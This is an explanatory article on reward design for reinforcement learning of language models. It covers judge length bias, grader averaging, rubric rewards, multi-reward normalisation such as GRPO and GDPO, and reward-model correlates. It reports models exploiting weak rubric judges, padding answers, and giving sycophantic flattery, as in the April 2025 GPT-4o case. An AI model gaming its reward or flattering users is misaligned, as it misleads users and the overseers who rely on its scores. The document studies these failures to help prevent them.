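The penalty still cancels the reward for padding, since the complete and padded answers tie. But it also penalizes the 500 tokens that the question needs, which the judge did not over-reward, so the incomplete answer scores highest. A better penalty would start at a different length for each question, perhaps based on the length of a reference solution.

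The developer can better estimate the judge's bias toward longer answers by comparing its scores for answers of different lengths that careful human raters consider equally good. If the developer only measures how the score rises with length, the estimate will include any real benefit of longer answers.

Learned reward models can acquire the same bias from their training data. If people chose the longer of two answers more often, the reward model can learn to use length as a sign of quality. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that the usual training method captures which answer people prefer but not by how much. A length penalty that suits one reward model may therefore be too weak or too strong for another. The penalty may also stop working during training, once the policy produces answers much longer than those the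 developer used to estimate the bias.

### A metric that rewarded long lists

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang et al., 2026) corrected a bias of this kind in a model that watches a video clip and names the emotions it shows. The model can use any words, so the metric groups related ones using emotion wheels, which are diagrams of how emotions relate. Adding a synonym doesn't affect the score, but adding a different emotion gives the model another chance to match the reference list. When trained on this metric, the model produced long, redundant lists.

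Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for lists longer than the reference. Each one multiplies the score, so a list with no correct emotions scores zero however short it is. This has much the same effect as applying a length term only when the answer is correct. The table gives the multipliers for a list of $n$ words when the reference has $m$.

| Penalty | Multiplier | 6 words listed, 3 in reference | Test score |
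|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
| Logarithmic | $\log m / \log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| Proportional | $m / n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Strict | $1/(n - m + 1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered scores by less than one point. Lian and colleagues recommend the two milder ones because the strict penalty made the reward deteriorate. The differences between the penalties are small, similar to the variation between repeated runs with the same penalty.

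The test score comes from the same metric that favoured long lists, so it can't show whether the remaining words describe the emotions any better.

The logarithmic penalty is meant to be the mildest, but when the reference contains only one word, $\log m$ is zero, so by the published formula any longer list scores zero. Under either of the other penalties, a two-word list would keep half its score.

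### Averaging several graders

When a developer doesn't know how a grader is wrong, one option is to average its scores with those of other graders. This helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose two graders' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

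For $n$ such graders, the fraction that remains is $\rho + (1-\rho)/n$. As the number of graders grows, this approaches $\rho$ and not zero.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 2 graders | With 10 | With unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 90% |

Judges' errors might be correlated because, for example, they all prefer longer responses. If every judge adds 0.5 to the score for each hundred unnecessary tokens, averaging their scores leaves that bias unchanged. Two judges built on the same language model, or trained on the same human preferences, may share such errors and so be little better than one.

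Adding a poor grader can make the reward less accurate. If two graders' errors are independent, an unweighted average of their scores is more accurate than the first grader's score alone only if the second grader's error variance is less than three times the first's.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied how these errors affect a model trained with a KL penalty. If training finds the best policy for a reward $r$, the probability of each output is proportional to

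$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\; e^{\,r(o)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a grader overrates one output by 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the error makes that output 1.65 times as likely relative to the others. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it makes the output about 148 times as likely. A weak KL penalty can therefore turn a small scoring error into a large change in behaviour.

As the number of graders $n$ grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their average score provably approaches what training with a perfect grader would achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about four times as many graders.

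The proof assumes that the graders are independent and that their errors average to zero for every output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover a set of graders that all favour long answers. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, and PPO and GRPO both fell well short of it in their experiments on safety and summarisation. Those experiments didn't test averaging. As evidence that averaging works in practice, they cite earlier studies, including one by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that it reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

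### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that needs only one grader and an estimate of how reliable it is. It applies when the grader's score has a known correlation $c$ with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Many reward functions have that correlation with the score, and any of them could be the true one. The method trains the policy to get as much reward as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward.

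If the true reward belongs to this set, the policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

$$c\,P - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{D - P^2}$$

Here $P$ is the improvement in the proxy score, and $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. Both improvements are in standard deviations. The guarantee holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes visits.

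Suppose training raises the proxy score by one standard deviation and $D$ is 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations, but with a correlation of 0.4 it could fall by as much as 0.52. If the same proxy gain took a larger change in behaviour, with $D$ at 5, the guaranteed rise at a correlation of 0.9 would be only 0.03. The method therefore works much like a KL penalty that gets stronger when the proxy is less reliable.

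Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on five tasks, some of which had flaws like those described above. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out a political factor that had as much weight as infections in the true reward. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward used commuting time. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of an earlier method, as expected, because their method maximises worst-case performance. The policies also stayed competitive on the true reward.

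In one language-model training task, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy score and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case result was lower than the new method's.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It can show the designer which features a policy does badly on, and therefore where a second measure might help. But its advantage shrank when the researchers evaluated it with features that were missing from training. The correlation is also hard to set, because a developer can't calculate it without the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

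### Rubrics as many small measures

A developer can also replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each prompt. The criteria for a medical question might be that the answer names the likely cause and mentions when to seek urgent care. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Several projects, including *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), use this approach to extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer.

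Each criterion in a rubric is a small proxy, so a rubric can cover features that a single score might miss. But the same judge usually marks every criterion, so errors don't average out as well as the number of criteria might suggest.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far models exploit such judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each subject.

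Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. The table shows the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. These figures are conservative because they count a credit as wrong only when the panel was unanimous. Larger models had the same problem, with similar medical results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

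A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, supports the panel's verdict. When the model was trained with the weaker judge, its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, its score kept rising and finished at 0.316. Rubric training can therefore produce real gains, but the choice of judge affects how long they last.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. A judge might credit an answer that met only part of a criterion, credit a point the answer never stated, or accept something on the same topic in place of the specific claim required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that averaging the two would leave some errors in place. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into separate criteria might prevent some mistakes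 in the first group, the largest at 36%.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel of judges. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. As training succeeds, seeing the rubric should make less difference to what the model writes. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weaker judge, the training reward was still rising near the end of the run, long after the panel's score had peaked. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training without adding it to the reward, so training would not reward the model for exploiting it.

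A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, language models grading by the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while language models judging overall quality without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers had improved mainly in completeness and on criteria for whether an answer mentions something, but they had become less factually correct, relevant and concise. The judges of overall quality preferred the original model even though language-model judges tend to favour long answers and the criteria behind the trained model's gains were associated with longer answers.

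The rubrics in these experiments gave credit for desirable features but never deducted it for undesirable ones. An extra claim could therefore raise the score if it matched a criterion, and a false or irrelevant claim would not lower the score unless it caused the answer to fail another criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' reward formula allows criteria that penalise faults. Adding them would address the omission directly, provided the judge can detect false claims.

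## What happens when several terms are added into one score?

The weight on each added term determines how much loss in main reward a gain on that term can offset. Designers often set the weight without working out this tradeoff.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose output A has the higher main reward $m$ and output B has the higher auxiliary score $a$. With a weight of $w$ on the auxiliary term, B gets the higher total when

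$$w > \frac{m_A - m_B}{a_B - a_A}$$

When a weighted auxiliary term is added to the main reward, the ranking of two outputs reverses once the weight exceeds the loss in main reward divided by the gain in the auxiliary term. For example, program A passes 90% of its tests and scores 0.2 for brevity, while program B passes 70% and scores 0.7. Choosing B loses 0.2 in main reward and gains 0.5 in brevity, so B ranks higher when the weight is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the totals are 0.96 for A and 0.91 for B. At 0.5, they are 1.00 and 1.05.

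If all rewards are yes-or-no and correctness is worth 1, a single auxiliary term weighted below 1 can't raise a wrong answer above a correct one. Several terms together can if their weights sum to more than 1. With three auxiliary terms at 0.4 each, a wrong answer that satisfies all three scores 1.2, while a correct answer that satisfies none scores 1.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train models to write Python with a seven-part reward that always gives a program that passes every test a higher total than one that fails. Passing every test is worth 0.60. A failing program can outscore a passing one on only two of the other parts, correct format (0.05) and structural similarity to a reference solution (0.30), which add up to 0.35.

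Even then, the model may give up some correctness, because training favours whichever way of writing earns more on average. Suppose the maths model can write at length or briefly, with these results:

| Way of writing | Correct | Within length limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Short | 60% | 90% | 55% |

Switching to short answers loses 0.2 in correctness and gains 0.6 in length reward, so short answers score higher on average once the length reward's weight exceeds 0.33. At a weight of 0.5, every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, but the short style averages 1.05 and the long style 0.95, so the model raises its score by solving fewer problems.

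A designer may want such a trade. The language-consistency term in DeepSeek-R1 is an example. If keeping to one language raised the share of words in the target language from 80% to 100% and cost one percentage point of accuracy, any weight above 0.05 would favour it. (These figures are invented, since DeepSeek described the cost only as slight.)

### Normalising the sum or the parts

GRPO makes these exchange rates harder to interpret because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −0.707 and +0.707 in both cases, because doubling the difference also doubles the standard deviation.

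Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

When the second rollout earns one reward, the advantages are still −0.707 and +0.707, because the rollouts tie on the other reward, which contributes nothing. When it earns both, the advantages are −1.414 and +1.414. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

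Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't preserve every distinction between rollouts. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that each total 1, two because they earn the first reward and the third because it earns the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues claim the advantages are non-zero. The first reward contributes +0.577, +0.577 and −1.155, and the second contributes the opposite amounts, so they cancel.

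It is also debatable whether outputs with equal totals should get different advantages. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to outputs in a group with equal totals. If the weights express the trade-offs that the designer would accept, those outputs are equally good and should get the same advantage. The case for normalising each reward separately is stronger when the designer chose the weights arbitrarily, or when one reward varies over a much wider range than another.

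### Learning to call tools

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on a tool-calling task, in which the model chooses external functions and supplies their arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with four rollouts per question and averaged the results over five runs. They also tried a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

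| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Removing the division gives the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, but the model trained this way never learned the format. It even stopped producing the few correctly formatted answers it had given before training.

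Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of instability, but the difference in scale may also explain it. Correctness can differ by 6 between rollouts, and format by only 1. When the rollouts tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges a format difference to the usual size. Without the division, the difference stays small.

GDPO's advantage was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter version. It reached 40.87% accuracy, against 39.20% for GRPO, and the two methods produced correct formatting at nearly the same rate.

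### An easy reward and a hard one

The mathematics experiment combined two rewards, one much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Each response received 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for being at most 4,000 tokens long, whether or not the answer was correct.

The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

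An easy reward can dominate training partly because it varies between rollouts on more prompts. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under an idealised version of GDPO, each reward's share of the squared advantages is proportional to the number of prompts on which that reward differs between rollouts. If the length reward varies on 90% of problems and the correctness reward on 30%, length contributes three times as much to the squared advantages at equal weights. On problems the model never solves, only the length reward differs between rollouts.

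A model sometimes learns the main reward faster than an auxiliary one. In a tool-calling run described in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. A developer therefore has to track each reward separately during training to see which one the model is learning.

One response to the fall in correctness is to lower the weight on length, which Liu and colleagues tried with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of AIME responses over the limit, which stayed between 2.1% and 2.5% with GRPO and between 0.2% and 1.5% with GDPO. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, to 4.9% with GRPO and 3.9% with GDPO.

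The example of long and short writing suggests why. The threshold weight there was 0.33, so the short style scores higher at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the long style only at 0.25. The real model can choose from many styles, so its behaviour needn't switch as abruptly, but moderate changes in weight may still leave the same style scoring highest.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

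Liu and colleagues then made the length term conditional on correctness. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME with the length term weighted at 1.

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | correct short answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
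| GDPO | correct short answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditioned term, the model scored higher than before training and still kept most responses short. The accuracy figures need some caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report five-run averages only for tool calling.

The average over all five mathematics benchmarks is a steadier measure. Conditioning raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%, while GRPO's stayed at 68.3%. But GDPO also changes how much each reward counts, so comparing the two methods at the same nominal weight isn't fair. When Liu and colleagues lowered GRPO's length weight to 0.5, its average accuracy also reached 70.4%. At that accuracy, 17.1% of GRPO's responses were over the length limit, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's, so GDPO's remaining advantage is in keeping answers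 short.

Conditioning works partly by raising the weight the length reward needs before short answers score higher than long ones. In the earlier example, switching from long to short answers raises the share that are both correct and within the limit from 30% to 55%. The model loses 0.2 in correctness reward and gains only 0.25 in length reward before weighting, so the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.8. The long style now scores higher at a weight of 0.5, though the short style would still score higher at a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues write that conditioning forces a model to maximise the more important reward first, but a model can still score higher with a style that makes wrong answers more common.

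The drawback of conditioning the length term on correctness is that it gives the model no incentive to keep wrong answers short. This probably explains why 12.3% of responses were over the limit on AIME but only 1.4% were on the easier MATH problems, where the model was right 94% of the time.

The condition can also be length rather than correctness. A caption can be fluent because it is too short to contain much, or accurate but long and repetitive. Ye and colleagues therefore reward fluency only when the caption's length is within a set range around a reference caption's length. They argue that a penalty proportional to length would push the model towards the reference length too early and limit exploration.

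Liu and colleagues also added a third reward in a programming task, for code that runs without errors. The first two rewards were for passing tests and, if a program passed them all, for brevity. With GDPO, adding the third reward cut the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5% and left the test pass rate almost unchanged. On another benchmark, TACO, it cut the share from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. The same weights therefore gave a different trade-off on each benchmark.

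### When a rare failure counts too much

Separate normalisation has a cost of its own. If all but one of $n$ rollouts pass a check, the one that fails gets an advantage on that term of

$$-\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). If 15 of 16 rollouts pass, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the failed rollout gets −3.75. The size of the reward makes no difference, so a missing tag and a dangerous error would both get −3.75 unless the designer weighted them differently.

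Suppose that four of the 16 rollouts solve a hard problem and that one of these four has its answer in the wrong tags. With equal weights, the advantages before the final rescaling are:

| Rollouts | From correctness | From format | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, wrong tags | +1.68 | −3.75 | −2.07 |
| 3 correct, right tags | +1.68 | +0.25 | +1.93 |
| 12 wrong, right tags | −0.56 | +0.25 | −0.31 |

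Training pushes the correct answer in the wrong tags down almost seven times as hard as each wrong answer. With ordinary GRPO, each of these answers would have a total reward of 1 and an advantage of −0.47. This is also a problem, but a much milder one.

Separate normalisation multiplies the reversal threshold by the auxiliary term's standard deviation and divides it by the main reward's. Here the threshold falls from 1 to 0.25 / 0.447 = 0.56. Because the standard deviations differ between prompts and change during training, the relative weight of the two terms does too. As format errors become rarer, each remaining error counts for more.

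Dividing by a small standard deviation can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves this for GRPO, where prompts whose rewards hardly vary produce disproportionately noisy updates. If each term is normalised separately, the same could happen to any term that hardly varies.

Ordinary GRPO also has the rare-failure problem. If all 16 rollouts are correct and one has the wrong tags, that rollout gets −3.75 whatever the weight on format, because the weight cancels when the scores are normalised. In the training runs reported in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), an added reward accounted for most of the variation within each group, and training collapsed at every weight tried, over a tenfold range. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so a weight of 0.1 would reduce the format failure's −3.75 to −0.375. A designer who uses GDPO can therefore control how much minor requirements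 count, but has to set their weights with rare failures in mind.

### Tests by other researchers

Later work in 2026 gives mixed support for normalising each reward term separately. Hu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on programming, using their seven-part reward and four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The figures are the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
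|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GRPO and GDPO performed about the same except on the largest model. CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' proposed method, did best at every model size. It subtracts the mean from the summed reward, as GRPO does, and then divides by a number based on how strongly the rewards correlate. That number is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the relative weights of the rewards stay as the designer set them and only the influence of each prompt changes. If the result holds up, some of the benefit attributed to keeping rewards separate may come from weighting prompts differently.

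In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a correctness reward and a strict length reward that fell to zero at 2,048 tokens. They used two or three training runs per method and averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
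| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO (Wang and colleagues' method) | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO produced more accurate and shorter answers than GRPO, but both left the model less accurate than it was before training. On AIME, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 22.2% with GDPO and to 8.3% with GRPO. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, reduced the loss of accuracy from an unconditioned length reward but did not prevent it.

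Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own than GDPO. Other groups adopted separate normalisation and tested training without it. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that generate several tokens at once, rewarding both accuracy and speed. Without separate normalisation, training was noisier and slower and peaked at a lower reward. They also discarded any prompt on which every rollout was wrong, because the model would then have learned only from the speed reward.

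Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained a model without an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with its own other answers and for being confident. When they summed the two rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. Separate normalisation should help most in cases like this, where the rewards have very different scales. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, also cite differences in scale as their reason for proposing a method equivalent to separate normalisation, under another name.

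*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training models on one or a few GPUs, has a negative report on GDPO in a chapter called "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". When a model starts to exploit a combined score, Verma recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness. One practitioner's runs are weak evidence against the method, but published papers may leave out many failures of this kind.

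### Keeping the main reward first

A developer can rule out some reversals. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) normalises the main and auxiliary rewards separately, but combines them so that the auxiliary reward can't change the sign of the main reward's advantage. A rollout that scores below average on the main reward therefore never ranks above one that scores above average on it. In the example with the wrong tags, the correct answer would stay ahead of all 12 wrong ones. This method suits a developer who always puts the main reward first, but not one who would accept slightly lower quality for much shorter responses.

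Wang and colleagues' SA-MRPO adjusts the weights during training. It multiplies each weight by

$$(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $s_k$ is the reward's current average as a fraction of its possible range, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the adjustment. A reward that the model already earns nearly every time then counts for little.

If the whole batch resembled the group of 16, the average reward would be 0.9375 for format and 0.25 for correctness. With $\gamma$ at 0.75, the setting that produced the 49.9% in the table, the multipliers are 0.125 for format and 0.81 for correctness. The correct answer in the wrong tags then gets an advantage of +0.88 instead of −2.07. Any $\gamma$ above about 0.32 would make that advantage positive.

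In another set of 15 comparisons with GDPO, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12, but in 10 it had more responses over the length limit. Adaptive weights don't always help. Two other adaptive methods that Wang and colleagues tested averaged about 40%, less than GDPO with fixed weights. SA-MRPO's 2.5-point lead over SAW is close to the variation between training runs.

The formula also treats a low score as room for improvement. If half the problems are too hard for the model, or the answer key is wrong, the correctness score stays low and keeps a high weight even when the model has little left to gain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

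### Setting a level instead of a price

Sometimes a designer knows how well the second goal needs to be met, such as 90% of answers within the length limit, but not what weight would achieve that. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the weight was a poor predictor of the result. The table shows the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens when only correct answers could earn the length reward.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
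|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With GDPO, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 more than doubled the share of over-long responses, and reducing it further made almost no difference. A designer who wanted 20% of responses to be over-long would have had to find a weight between 0.75 and 1 by trial and error.

Constrained optimisation lets the designer specify the level directly. Training maximises the average main reward on the condition that the average auxiliary reward is at least $c$. The weight, usually written $\lambda$ and called a Lagrange multiplier, then adjusts itself:

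$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \text{average } r_{\text{aux}})\right)$$

$\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose $c$ is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The weight rises by 0.1 if only 70% of answers are within the limit, and falls by 0.025 if 95% are. Once the model exceeds the requirement, the weight can drop to zero, leaving only the main reward.

This idea is older than GDPO. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) applied it to several learned reward models, each of which stopped being a useful guide once its score passed a certain point, and used constraints to keep the policy from going beyond those points. Safe RLHF, also from 2023, separates helpfulness from harmlessness and, as Liu and colleagues note, adjusts the balance between them during training.

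Constraints and adaptive weights both reduce the influence of a requirement that the model already meets, but they respond differently if the model's score on it gets worse. SA-MRPO's adaptive weight rises a little as the score falls, which doesn't guarantee that the score will recover. Under a constraint, the weight keeps rising for as long as the model misses the required level. This gives firmer control if the model can reach that level, but if it can't, the weight grows without limit and eventually outweighs the main reward. For example, a model required to give short answers to problems that need long ones would end up giving short, incorrect answers.

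Wang and colleagues didn't include a constrained method in their comparison, so it can't show which approach works better in practice. For length, a constraint seems more natural when a fixed computing budget sets the limit. A weight makes more sense when every token saved has some value and the designer can estimate how much accuracy a saved token is worth.

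## How have added terms distorted trained models?

A designer can only set a sensible weight or constraint for effects that someone measures. OpenAI has described two cases in which an added reward probably changed behaviour that the company's tests didn't track. In one case a model began to flatter its users, and in the other several models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### A reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

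On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this didn't serve them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's short first account, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

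OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the shift larger.

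Added terms can dilute the main reward. Its formula stays the same, but it has less influence on which answers training reinforces. Testing one change at a time can miss the problem. Suppose the main reward puts a candid reply 0.2 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three added terms favours the flattering reply by 0.08. With any one of these terms, the candid reply still leads by 0.12, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. The parallel is only loose, because those changes included memory and fresher data, which aren't reward terms, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they would weaken a reward.

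Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test used to approve releases measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

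The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a developer who trains on approval and then measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement.

How much each change contributed remains unproven. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor an ablation. OpenAI had seen the memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so the recovery can't be traced to any one of them. The thumbs reward is the most plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether leaving it out would have been enough to prevent the problem.

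### The same kind of reward at three weights

An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. They added this reward to those for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on Love, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

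| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weight on helpfulness never changed, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% at the highest setting, and the helpfulness score fell too. This is also dilution, but in a slightly different form. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the Love reward took up a share of the training as well as of the score.

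The goodbyes have another cause. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A farewell doesn't improve the conversation, so it is an accidental correlate, a feature that happens to accompany what the designer wants to reward. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

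A weight of 0.1 produced most of the increase in "bye" but only about a third of the gain in reactions. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes when they read that version's replies, so the change was detectable in word counts before they noticed it by reading.

They knew that length is a common correlate, so they made sure that the Love model's scores depended little on it, and the average reply length changed by no more than 2%. Other correlates are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that was inadvertently trained to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

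### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a correlate that was even harder to foresee. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

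The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By these figures, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

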